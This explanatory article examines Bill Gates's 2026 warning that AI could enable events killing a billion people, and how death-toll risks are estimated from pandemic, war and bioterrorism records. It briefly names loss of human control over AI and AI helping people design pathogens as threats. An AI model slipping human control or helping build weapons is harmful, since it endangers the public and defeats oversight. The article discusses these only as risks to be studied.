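# Bill Gates's warning that AI could cause a billion deaths, and how such death tolls are estimated

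## What Gates said, and what a death toll estimate has to state

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and now chairs the Gates Foundation, one of the largest private funders of work on infectious disease. In September 2026 he said on American television that artificial intelligence (AI) is powerful enough to cause events that kill a billion people. Researchers who study catastrophic risk estimate how often rare disasters happen and how many people they kill. Epidemiologists, insurers and defence planners have made such estimates for decades, for pandemics, earthquakes and nuclear war. Deaths from AI are harder to estimate because no AI system has yet caused a disaster on anything like the scale Gates described. Estimates for AI therefore have to draw on the record of past catastrophes, models of how a disease spreads or a power grid fails, tests of what AI systems can do, and expert judgement.

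Gates worries mainly about people who use AI to do harm. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can answer expert questions, write software and work through long technical tasks. The skills that help a laboratory design a medicine overlap with those that would help someone design a weapon. Gates said in the television interview that he wished it were easier to tell the two intentions apart (Reyes, 2026, *AI could be used to kill 1 billion people, Bill Gates warns*, New York Post).

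### The interview of 27 September 2026

Gates gave the warning on *Meet the Press*, NBC's Sunday political interview show, and NBC released excerpts two days before the broadcast. *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him from those excerpts as calling AI "certainly powerful enough" to set off events that would kill a billion people. He then added that it is "pretty hard to get to 100%", a qualification most headlines dropped, though he said no weapon has ever been as powerful as "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools".

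The interviewer, Kristen Welker, had asked whether AI could end humanity, according to the paraphrase in *AI could cause billion deaths* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. On that reading, Gates's "100%" meant everyone alive, and Reyes took it the same way, adding "of humanity" in brackets. So Gates was answering a question about extinction, and his answer was roughly that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone but could kill a billion people. The billion looks like a round number for an unprecedented catastrophe that most people would survive, rather than the output of a calculation.

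Some reports changed Gates's claim. Scribner opened by saying that Gates could see a future in which AI wipes out humanity, which is close to the opposite of the "pretty hard" in the quotation further down. The headline of Bolt (2026), *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths*, turned one billion into several. Leeman (2026), *Trump Says Bill Gates Loves AI*, called the remark a prediction, though Gates had only described what AI is powerful enough to do. McKay (2026), *Bill Gates Suggests He's the Man to Convince Donald Trump*, added the condition that all this might happen if no one does anything. The condition is McKay's summary, but it fits the rest of the interview, in which Gates asked for a law requiring safeguards and monitoring in every AI system and said the law would not slow the industry dramatically.

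### The claims around it

Gates had been warning about AI for a month before this. On 26 August 2026 he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on its dangers and gave a round of interviews. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* reported that in one of them he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course. Nobody can convert that into a chance of mass death, because the outcome includes lost jobs, damaged relationships and the loss of control over AI as well as attacks. He was more specific about biology in an interview with the New York Times, where, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said that a few people with access to advanced AI could be enough to develop new pathogens.

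The most numerical of the August claims concerned bioterrorism. According to a summary in Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, Gates now considers bioterrorism a risk some 50 times as great as a natural pandemic. In January, in a public letter that GeekWire reported, he had ranked the two in the same order but without a multiple, calling an AI-designed weapon in the hands of a non-government group "an even greater risk". The Tech Brew summary doesn't explain why he moved from "greater" to "50 times greater" in under eight months. It also doesn't define "risk", which could mean the chance of each event or the deaths to expect from each. The first reading is hard to reconcile with his own earlier forecast, since Fortune (2025) quoted him putting the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years at 10 to 15%, and 50 times that is more than 100%.

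Gates told GeekWire in August that people in the AI industry had for years named thresholds at which they would stop and think hard before going on. He listed five: AI that makes it easier to build a bioweapon, AI that makes it easier to launch a cyberattack, machines on which people come to depend emotionally, the loss of large numbers of jobs, and the loss of control over the technology itself. He said the industry was "in the process of crossing" all of them. On 29 September the New York Times published a conversation between Gates and its columnist Ezra Klein. According to *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026), Gates said in that conversation that the cyber and biological thresholds had both been crossed early in 2026.

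Gates also gave Klein a second death toll. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, quoted him as saying that AI's ability "to empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions" already exists. He called such misuse the "imminent risk" and put it ahead of loss of human control over AI, which he treated as a longer-term problem. In November, Gates gave a third, much vaguer toll at a Financial Times conference in London. Ginzburg (2026), in *ביל גייטס*, a Hebrew report for the Israeli news site Ynet, reported him as saying that an AI-assisted biological event could do significantly more damage than COVID-19.

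Within about six weeks, Gates had described the danger as worse than COVID-19, as hundreds of millions of deaths, and as a billion deaths. These descriptions are consistent, because an event that could kill a billion people could also kill fewer, but they suggest that he was conveying a rough scale each time rather than reporting a calculated result. In journalists' reports of the NBC interview, the conversation with Klein and the London speech, he gave no probability or date for any of the three tolls, and no calculation that another person could check.

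The most prominent replies were political. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a Democratic hoax and insisted that Gates was fully committed to the technology, Leeman reported. Bolt argued that a competitive, free AI market is the best defence. A more technical critic, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, had answered the August essay before the billion figure came up. GeekWire listed his reply under a headline saying Gates had "the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription". Etzioni's dispute with Gates is about remedies, and none of the three argues for a particular death toll, whether a billion or fewer.

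### How large a billion is

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, so a billion deaths would be roughly 12% of humanity. No single event on record has killed close to that many people.

Gates has long used the twentieth century as a point of comparison. Fortune (2015) described a chart he liked to show of deaths over that century, with a spike of about 65 million for the Second World War and another, almost as tall, for the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919. Historians disagree about the influenza toll, which Fortune put at 30 to 50 million and Business Insider at 50 to 100 million. A billion deaths would be about 15 times the war's toll and 10 to 33 times the pandemic's.

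The best measure of COVID-19's death toll is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number statisticians would have expected from earlier years. It includes people who died of the disease without a diagnosis and people who died because hospitals were full. The World Health Organization estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, or about 0.2% of the world's population. A billion deaths would be about 67 times as many. Gates has given a much higher death toll for COVID-19. In *Gates*, Bos quoted him telling the journalist Katie Couric that the pandemic killed 1% of people, which would be around 80 million.

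Raw counts make past disasters look smaller relative to a modern one, though, because the world's population has grown. About 1.8 billion people were alive in 1918, so the influenza killed between 1.7% and 5.6% of them, depending on which estimate one accepts. The Second World War killed a little under 3% of a population of about 2.3 billion. If a pandemic killed the same share of people today as the 1918 influenza did, between 140 and 460 million would die. The lower of Gates's two September figures, "hundreds of millions", is therefore what a repeat of 1918 could mean today without modern medicine. His higher figure, a billion, would require something that killed at least twice as large a share of the population as the highest estimate for 1918.

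### Five ways of stating a risk to life

"A billion deaths" is a possible toll, meaning the number of deaths an event could cause, stated without a probability. "This epidemic could kill 1 billion people" is an example. Possible tolls are useful for deciding what deserves study, but they are easy to come up with. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone alive, but a government can't decide how much to spend on telescopes to look for asteroids from that fact alone.

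An exceedance probability is the chance that deaths pass a stated number within a stated period, for instance a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single epidemic kills more than 100 million people before 2037. Anyone who states one commits to a threshold, a chance and a deadline, each of which other people can dispute separately.

Expected deaths fold a whole range of outcomes into one figure. The method is to multiply each possible toll by its probability and add up the results:

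expected deaths = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + …

Each *d* is a toll and each *p* is the chance of that toll. A hypothetical decade has a 1% chance of an event that kills 10 million people, a 0.1% chance of one that kills a billion, and no deaths otherwise. The first term is 100,000 and the second is 1 million, so expected deaths are 1.1 million. This is an average, not a prediction, since no such decade has 1.1 million deaths and almost 99 out of 100 have none.

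The example also shows why arguments over numbers like Gates's are hard to settle. The total depends mostly on the probability of the billion-death event, which is the quantity people know least about. That event is ten times less likely than the smaller one but accounts for ten elevenths of expected deaths. If a sceptic puts its probability at 0.01% rather than 0.1%, expected deaths fall from 1.1 million to 200,000. Yet hardly anyone can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition, because both feel "very unlikely".

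The time horizon is the period an estimate covers, and it can change the number greatly. A risk of 0.1% a year, if it stays constant, adds up to about 1% over ten years and about 7% by 2100, so two experts who quote 1% and 7% may be assuming the same yearly risk. A constant yearly risk is a doubtful assumption for AI, because the systems improve from month to month and defences may improve too.

Finally, an estimate has to state what share of the risk AI adds. If the chance of some catastrophe over a decade would be 0.4% without AI and is 0.5% with it, then AI adds 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of the total. This share can't be worked out from the size of a possible toll. Gates told Couric that the next pandemic could kill more than 10% of people, which Bos calculated as more than 800 million. If an ordinary pandemic could already kill close to a billion people, then AI would have to add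 to the risk by making such an event more likely or by enabling more people to cause one.

Set against these measures, Gates's statements over the years fall into a pattern.

| Date | Event | Deaths | Chance | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Epidemic far worse than Ebola | No figure | Well over 50% | His lifetime |
| 2017 | Epidemic, natural or deliberate | Tens of millions | None given | None given |
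| January 2025 | Natural pandemic | No figure | 10 to 15% | Four years |
| August 2026 | Bioterrorism | No figure | About 50 times the "risk" of a natural pandemic | None given |
| 27 September 2026 | Events that AI drives | A billion | None given | None given |
| 29 September 2026 | Bioterrorist with AI | Hundreds of millions | None given | Ability "exists today" |
| November 2026 | Biological event with help from AI | Significantly worse than COVID-19 | None given | None given |

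When Gates talks about epidemics in general, or natural ones, he can be quite precise about how likely they are and over what period. Even "in my lifetime" meant a few decades, since he was 59 in 2015. For deliberate attacks, he usually gives death tolls without chances. The closest he comes to a chance is the August multiple, which has no toll or period attached. He was already giving tolls without chances before the current generation of AI. The 2017 row comes from a speech at the Munich Security Conference, where, Fortune (2017) reported, he said that bioterrorism could kill more people than nuclear weapons. The difference is reasonable, because researchers can work out a rate from the record of natural pandemics, but there is no record of attacks on this scale. As a result, no row of the table gives both a death toll and a probability for the same event, and both are needed to calculate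 expected deaths.

Other people's warnings from those years were only slightly more detailed. Business Insider reported that, according to epidemiologists, a fast-spreading airborne disease could kill over 30 million people within a year, and there was a "reasonable probability" of such an outbreak within 10 to 15 years. That warning includes an event, a death toll and a time horizon, but no numerical probability.

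### What an estimate has to answer

A death toll estimate has to state which event it covers. Gates spoke of "events" and has named both biological attacks and cyberattacks, which kill in different ways. Vice reported in 2017 that disease worried him most because someone using nuclear weapons would probably stop after killing 100 million people, whereas a contagious disease keeps spreading by itself. If he is right, a billion deaths is far more plausible for an epidemic than for a power grid failure, and an estimate that combines the two obscures how its total was reached.

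A death toll estimate has to state how likely the deaths are and by when. "That exists today" describes what someone could do now. Putting a date on an attack also requires judging whether anyone with the ability wants to carry one out, and whether they would succeed.

A death toll estimate has to state what it is comparing against. A comparison with a world that has no advanced AI helps more in assigning blame than in choosing a policy, because that world is no longer an option. For a government, it is more useful to compare AI as companies now release it with AI under the compulsory monitoring that Gates wants. The difference in deaths between those two cases is the number a law could prevent. Gates's proposals are meant to prevent those deaths, but he did not estimate how many there would be in his September remarks.

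According to Constantin, Gates gave Klein two reasons: that AI models now find security flaws in code that people had been checking for more than 20 years, and that small groups with the latest tools can do the kind of pathogen design that once took a nation state. Both are claims about ability. Ginzburg pointed out that building a biological weapon still takes laboratory skill, equipment and practical experience that a chatbot can't provide. George Poste, one of the experts behind the World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates thinks this is one of the greatest threats to humanity* (2017), had gone further nine years earlier. He thought a serious bioterrorist attack was unlikely because it is so complex to carry out, and that the natural emergence of a highly dangerous disease was very likely. Gates now ranks the two risks in the opposite order. Poste was writing before any of today's AI systems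 existed, so the disagreement depends on how much of that complexity AI has since removed, and how much of it better information could ever remove.

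## What the history of pandemics, wars and attacks can show

Gates and Poste disagree about whether a natural pandemic or a deliberate attack is the greater danger. To estimate such risks, researchers usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. They choose a class of events, count them, divide by the number of years covered, and adjust for whatever has changed since. The choice of class can change the estimate several-fold.

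### Counting pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, listed 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. By the midpoint of the historical estimates, 18 of them killed at least a million people, and COVID-19 has since become the 19th. That is an average of one every 129 years, or a yearly chance of about 0.8%. But six of the 19 began after 1900, and counting from that year gives an average of one every 20 years, or a yearly chance of 5%.

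Other lists show an even larger jump. *Post-COVID-19*, a paper on the lessons of the pandemic, estimates that major pandemics came every 348 years on average up to 1855 and every 33 years since. Some of the increase is probably real, because people now live closer together and travel further, but some comes from better record-keeping. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* (2025) draws on 5,338 records of epidemics in China, only 247 of them from before the Ming dynasty began in 1368. According to the paper, better documentation may explain part of the apparent rise after 1400.

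Even within the past century, the estimated frequency of deadly epidemics depends on the period chosen. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) examined 1,368 epidemics since 1900. Thirteen epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people occurred between 1900 and 1960, about one every five years. The frequency after 1960 was significantly different, so a single rate calculated from both periods would not fit either.

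*Bill Gates says the odds of another pandemic* (Dyos, 2025) reports Gates's forecast of a 10 to 15% chance of a natural pandemic over four years. This looks like a modern base rate, since it works out to one pandemic every 25 to 38 years, and pandemics have averaged one every 33 years since 1855.

Death tolls also need to be adjusted for population growth. Cirillo and Taleb put the Black Death at 137.5 million deaths, about 35% of everyone then alive, and the sixth-century plague of Justinian at 62.5 million, about 29%. Scaled to the population of 2020, the Black Death would have killed 2.7 billion people and the plague of Justinian 2.2 billion. No epidemic in the past 2,450 years or so killed a billion people, but these two killed a share of humanity equal to more than a billion people in 2020. The plague of Justinian is the shakier case, because estimates of its toll run from 25 to 100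 million deaths, and the lowest scales up to slightly less than a billion.

### Heavy tails

Two events are too few to support a rate with any confidence. Researchers therefore fit a curve to the smaller events, which are more numerous, and extend it to the larger ones. The curve they use most often is a power law:

P(D > x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

Here *D* is the number of deaths in an event, *x_min* is the smallest toll the curve covers, and *x* is the toll of interest. The exponent α sets how fast the probability falls as tolls grow. For events that kill at least a million people, *x_min* is a million, and a billion is 1,000 times as large. If α is 1, the chance that such an event kills more than a billion is 1,000^(−1), or 1 in 1,000. If α is 0.5, the chance is 1,000^(−0.5), or about 1 in 32, which is about 32 times as high.

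A distribution like this has a heavy tail: a few extreme events account for most of the total deaths. Road accidents are different, since no single crash kills a noticeable share of a country's yearly total. With an α of 0.5, going from a million deaths to a billion multiplies the toll by 1,000 but divides the probability by only 32, so larger events contribute more to expected deaths than smaller ones. When α is 1 or less and nothing caps the toll, these contributions add up without limit, so the average is infinite. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, concludes that nobody should manage pandemic risk by an average or a single best estimate unless they have good reason to think a particular outbreak is different. That is sound advice about averages, but the probability of exceeding a given death toll remains finite and meaningful whatever the value of α.

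### Extending the curve to a billion

No pandemic can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb accounted for this limit by transforming the tolls so that the world's population, 7.7 billion in 2020, became infinity on the new scale. They fitted the curve on that scale and then converted the results back. The transformation barely changes tolls well below the limit, and even a billion becomes only about 1.07 billion. Their best fit covers epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and has an α of about 0.62. It implies that roughly 1 in 90 such epidemics would kill more than a billion people. But the exponent α is uncertain, and changing it by one standard error in either direction, with the rest of the fit unchanged, gives a range from about 1 in 34 to 1 in 535.

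In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues measured each epidemic's intensity, which is its deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Their record has 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls for 182. They stopped at 1945 to study how diseases behave without the vaccines and effective treatments that ended many later epidemics. The exponent was 0.71, somewhat less extreme than Cirillo and Taleb's.

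Marani and colleagues also accounted for changes in the frequency of epidemics, which varied ninefold over time. If epidemics were as frequent as they were around 1918, one as intense as that year's influenza would occur once every 91 years. At the frequency of 2000 to 2019, it would occur once every 400 years (95% confidence interval: 332 to 489). They estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 occurs once every 59 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which the researchers thought possible within decades, the 400-year interval would fall to 127 years.

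Both curves extend to a toll of a billion, though neither paper was about a toll that large. A billion deaths in one year would be about 21 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. The table compares the results of extending the two curves with the simple count of two great plagues.

| Basis | Average interval between billion-death epidemics |
|---|---|
| Two plagues that killed an equivalent share of humanity, since 429 BC | 1,200 years |
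| Cirillo and Taleb's curve, with the frequency of epidemics since 1900 | 1,600 years |
| Marani and colleagues' curve, with the frequency of 2000 to 2019, for a billion deaths in one year | 3,500 years |
| Cirillo and Taleb's curve, with the frequency since 429 BC | 8,500 years |

These intervals correspond to a yearly chance of 0.01% to 0.08%, or about 0.1% to 0.8% over a decade. The second and fourth rows use the same curve and differ only in the years over which epidemics were counted, which changes the estimate fivefold.

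### Is it legitimate to go beyond the largest event?

A curve fitted to past events might not hold for far larger ones. Álvaro Corral, a researcher in Barcelona, reanalysed the 72 epidemics in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) and argued that they don't establish a power law. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, fits them equally well. When he drew artificial data from a log-normal, the results looked just like the real data in every test that Cirillo and Taleb had used. A power law held up only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths, and its exponent kept rising as he raised the cut-off, as it would if the true distribution were log-normal.

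Corral's point matters a great deal for the average death toll, because a log-normal distribution has a finite average. It matters much less for the chance of a billion deaths. His fitted log-normal implies that about 1 in 150 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would pass a billion, compared with 1 in 90 on Cirillo and Taleb's curve. That chance depends far more on the minimum death toll used to fit the curve than on which of the two families of curve is chosen. When Corral fitted a power law to every epidemic above 33,000 deaths, he got an exponent of 0.344, which implies that about 1 in 19 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths would pass a billion.

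The historical death tolls are unreliable. To test whether this affected their results, Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of their data, changing every toll at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 that each left out between one and seven epidemics. The exponent stayed below 1 throughout the first test, and the second supported the same conclusion. But 20% is a small error for these records. Their own table gives a range of 17 to 100 million deaths for the 1918 influenza. Marani and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 50%, and their curve still held.

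Biology could also make the deadliest pandemics rarer than the curve predicts. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give several reasons. To kill almost everyone, a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and spread faster than people could detect and treat it. There is also often an evolutionary trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how easily it spreads. They respond that some populations did collapse almost completely. European diseases killed an estimated 86% of the Massachusett and 98% of the Western Abenaki, two Native American peoples. However, these peoples had no immunity and faced several diseases at once, so their losses show that such a collapse is biologically possible, but not how likely it is worldwide.

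Modern medicine is a better reason to doubt the table. Marani and colleagues chose to fit their curve to epidemics that had no effective treatment. They cite modelling which suggests that unchecked spread of COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. If governments and laboratories respond to the next severe pandemic at least as well as they did to COVID-19, the intervals in the table are too short. They could still be too long if new diseases are emerging more often. The intervals also describe only natural epidemics, and someone who designs a disease to kill isn't bound by the usual trade-offs of evolution.

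### The record of deliberate attacks

Biological attacks have been fairly common but have killed very few people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review that found 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015, which killed one person in total. The same review found 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only one that killed anyone was the 2001 anthrax letter attack in the United States, in which five people died.

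States have done more damage with biological weapons, though nothing near the scale Gates described. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 recorded or possible uses by states between 1915 and 2000. In the Second World War, Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. A billion deaths would be about 33,000 times as many. However, states may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any programme set out to build a weapon that could threaten all of humanity.

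At least one private group, the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, sought biological weapons in the early 1990s to bring about human extinction. It had wealth estimated in the hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and members with university degrees in science. As far as investigators know, its biological attacks killed nobody. Its deadliest attack, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. More than a dozen people died and thousands needed treatment.

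One interpretation is that such attacks are inherently hard. An attacker has to get every stage right, and much of the necessary skill comes only from practice, so money and degrees aren't enough. On this interpretation, Aum Shinrikyo was about as well placed to succeed as a private group is ever likely to be, and it still failed. The Japanese army had far greater resources and could act freely in occupied territory, but most of its attacks also had limited effects.

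The other reading is that Aum Shinrikyo lacked particular kinds of expertise, and AI may now supply them. A group without an experienced adviser can spend years on a mistake that a specialist would spot at once. The anthrax letters partly fit this reading. The US Justice Department concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. If that is right, one trained insider killed more people with a biological agent than the whole cult had. But the letters killed five people, so the sender's professional training and access didn't make the attack catastrophic.

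Millett and Snyder-Beattie name only one other group, R.I.S.E., that sought to destroy most of humanity with biological weapons. Two failures are too few to establish how often a serious attempt would succeed, but they do show that intent and money weren't enough with the tools of the time. The case for the second reading therefore has to rest on evidence about what AI changes, which the history of attacks before AI can't provide.

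### Three methods, one risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to use this record to estimate the probability that biological weapons would cause human extinction. Extinction is a far more extreme outcome than a billion deaths, but their paper shows how widely estimates from reasonable methods can differ.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie began with an informal survey from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. They called these answers highly subjective and probably unreliable.

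They then used an assessment of laboratory research on potential pandemic pathogens, which put the yearly chance that an accident in the United States starts a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016 to 0.8% a year. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. This gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.6 to 80 in 100 million.

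Their last method extrapolated from past violence using power laws. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, they used an exponent of 0.5, which makes the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people about 0.000014. They assumed one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, they used an exponent of 0.41 and assumed one new war every two years. They also assumed that biological weapons would cause the death toll in a tenth of the most extreme wars, and that a tenth of those wars would end in extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 0.5 in a million.

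| Method | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Expert survey, engineered pandemic | 2% by 2100 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016 to 0.008% per century |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | 0.005 to 0.014% per century |

The survey figure is 250 times the highest estimate from laboratory research and 12,500 times the lowest. Part of the gap arises because the people at the conference could take future technology into account, whereas the power laws project past violence forward unchanged. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accepted that their history-based figures leave out technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, which they considered the main source of future risk.

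The power-law figures are also sensitive to *x_min*. Millett and Snyder-Beattie effectively set it at one death, which treats every attack as having killed at least one person. The terrorism curve then gives an attack with a billion deaths about once in 32,000 years. But only 1 of the 42 recorded incidents killed anyone, and counting only lethal attacks lengthens the interval to about 1.3 million years. For war, setting *x_min* at one death understates the risk. Standard lists of wars include only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and setting *x_min* at 1,000 would multiply the estimated risk by 17.

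Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that this much uncertainty isn't reassuring, and for very small probabilities they have a point. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a yearly risk is one in a million but allows a 10% chance that it is one in a thousand. The average is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure they think most likely. But the argument has limits, because that average comes almost entirely from the 10% chance, which is itself a guess.

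### Testing "50 times"

Readers can use these base rates to check the claim, which Tech Brew attributed to Gates, that bioterrorism is about 50 times as great a risk as a natural pandemic.

He can't plausibly have meant that bioterrorist pandemics happen fifty times as often as natural ones. His forecast is equivalent to about 0.026 to 0.041 natural pandemics a year. Fifty times that would be about 1.3 to 2.0 bioterrorist pandemics a year, and there has never been one.

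He could have been comparing unlike events. About one bioterrorism incident a year has been recorded, including hoaxes, which is 24 to 38 times his rate for natural pandemics. Some of the other counts that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite would raise the ratio above 50. On that comparison, his claim would be roughly true, but it would also have been roughly true in 2014, and we could infer almost nothing about deaths from it.

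Perhaps Gates changed his mind in the nineteen months between the forecast and the multiple. According to Constantin's account of his views, AI crossed the biological danger threshold in that time. The underlying fear is much older, however. Shen (2017), in *Bill Gates Says There's Something Worse Than Nuclear War*, reported him warning world leaders about a genetically engineered virus. A change of mind about attacks can't by itself justify the comparison of frequencies, because he would also have to think natural pandemics had become far rarer, and he has given no sign of that.

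The number makes more sense as a comparison of expected deaths. If natural pandemics come about once in 33 years and kill 15 million people each, as COVID-19 did in its first two years, they cause about 450,000 expected deaths a year. Fifty times that is about 23 million a year. To reach that, attacks that each killed a billion people would have to happen about once in 44 years, and attacks that each killed 100 million would have to happen more than once in five years. The claim is even harder to support after allowing for the heavy tail of natural pandemics. Cirillo and Taleb's corrected average for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths is 20.1 million deaths, and there has been one such epidemic about every 17 years since 1900. Fifty times the resulting expected deaths would require a billion-death attack about every 17 years.

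The ratio looks most defensible when it compares attacks and natural pandemics that both kill on an extreme scale. Participants in the 2008 survey thought extinction from an engineered pandemic was 40 times as likely as extinction from a natural one. That is close to Gates's multiple of 50, although "engineered" also covers accidents and weapons built by states. For a toll of a billion, 50 times the natural rate of 0.01 to 0.08% a year would be about 0.6 to 4% a year. The absence of any such attack doesn't rule out such rates. Even if the risk had been constant since 1972, more than 50 years without an attack would exclude only rates above about 5.5% a year, at 95% confidence.

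But 0.6 to 4% a year is far higher than the history of terrorism suggests. The higher-risk version of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's curve, which counts every attack as lethal, gives a billion-death attack once every 32,000 years. For Gates's multiple to hold in this sense, AI and other advances would need to have made such an attack roughly 190 to 1,300 times as likely as that curve implies.

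## How deaths in a pandemic are calculated, and how past projections turned out

A list of past epidemics gives each one a death toll, but it doesn't show what kind of disease could kill a billion people. To work that out, epidemiologists split the toll into three parts:

deaths = population × share infected × share of the infected who die

Government planners use the same multiplication. Some years before COVID-19, the SNRA project team, which compared national risks for the US government, assumed that an influenza pandemic would make 25% of 307 million Americans ill and kill 0.2% of those patients. That gives about 154,000 deaths, with a range of 77,000 to 230,000 for fatality rates of 0.1% to 0.3%. COVID-19, a different disease from the one the team had planned for, killed more than 1.1 million Americans in three years, according to official counts.

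The share of infected people who die is easy to misstate because doctors never see many of the mild infections. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) cited evidence that health services had missed 40 to 50% of COVID-19 infections. If so, the death rate among known patients is up to twice the rate among everyone infected, and applying the patients' rate to all infections would overstate deaths by the same factor.

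### How far a disease spreads

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is below 1, an outbreak dies out. If it is above 1, the outbreak grows until so many people have had the disease that each new patient infects fewer than one other person. For an epidemic that meets no response at all, the final-size equation gives *z*, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease:

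z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The equation comes from counting contacts. In a population of *N* people, *z* × *N* catch the disease, and each of them has R0 contacts close enough to pass it on. If those contacts fall at random across the population, each person receives R0 × *z* of them on average, and the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0 × *z*). People who receive none escape infection, so the fraction who escape, 1 − *z*, equals exp(−R0 × *z*).

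Because *z* appears on both sides, the equation is usually solved by guessing and correcting. With an R0 of 2, a first guess of 50% gives 63% on the right-hand side. Putting 63% back in gives 72%, repeating the step gives 76%, and the result settles at about 80%. New infections start to fall much earlier, once half the population is immune, because only one of each patient's two contacts can then still catch the disease. But many people are infectious at that point, so the epidemic infects another 30% of the population before it ends.

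With 8.3 billion people alive, the equation shows how deadly a disease would have to be to kill a billion.

| R0 | Share infected | People infected | Share of the infected who must die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 1.5 billion | 68% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 2.6 billion | 38% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 4.8 billion | 21% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 6.6 billion | 15% |
| 3.0 | 94% | 7.8 billion | 13% |

For a pandemic to kill a billion people, 12% of those infected would have to die even if everyone alive caught the disease. Above an R0 of about 2, faster spread barely lowers the required fatality rate, because most people catch the disease anyway. Near an R0 of 1, small differences in R0 change the required rate greatly, and below about 1.07 fewer than a billion people are ever infected.

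Fifteen per cent is very high for a disease that spreads this widely. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 would kill 0.9% of the people it infected, and 9.3% of those aged 80 and over. So to kill a billion people, a disease with an R0 of 2 would have to be deadlier to the average person than COVID-19 was to the very old. SARS killed about 10% of the more than 8,000 people it infected in 2002 and 2003, but it never spread widely.

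### What the simple calculation leaves out

Real people don't mix at random, and someone whose whole family has already been ill has fewer chances to infect anyone new. Ferguson and colleagues simulated individuals who live in households and meet others at school, at work and in the wider community. With an R0 of 2.4, their epidemic infected 81% of the population, whereas the final-size equation gives 88%. Across the world's population, that difference would be more than 500 million infections.

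People also change their behavior when a disease frightens them. If they cut their contacts enough to bring the reproduction number from 2 down to 1.2, and keep it there, 2.6 billion people catch the disease instead of 6.6 billion, and 38% of them would have to die for deaths to reach a billion. Such a reduction is difficult to sustain. Some American cities closed schools, churches and bars early in the 1918 influenza pandemic and had fewer deaths overall, but transmission rebounded once they lifted the controls. Temporary measures save the most lives when a vaccine or treatment arrives before they end.

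Including other omitted factors would raise the projected toll. The 0.9% fatality rate assumed that hospitals would keep working. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital, that 30% of those would need critical care, and that half of the critical patients would die. About 1.3% of everyone infected would therefore need critical care. If critical care ran out and all of them died, the overall fatality rate would rise by about 70%, from 0.9% to almost 1.6%. This was a realistic worry, because at the peak of an uncontrolled epidemic in the simulation, patients needed more than 30 times the available critical care beds.

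The multiplication also leaves out people who die because food, power or medicine stops arriving when too many workers are ill or afraid to leave home. COVID-19 is a poor guide to those deaths because most supply chains kept running. A disease that killed 15% of its patients, many of them of working age, could disrupt supplies much more, and nobody has data from a modern economy that has been through one.

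### Where the tolls in policy exercises come from

Several well-known pandemic tolls come from tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an invented crisis. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran one called Event 201 in October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Its fictional pandemic had killed 65 million people when the scenario ended at 18 months, according to the center's *Event 201*.

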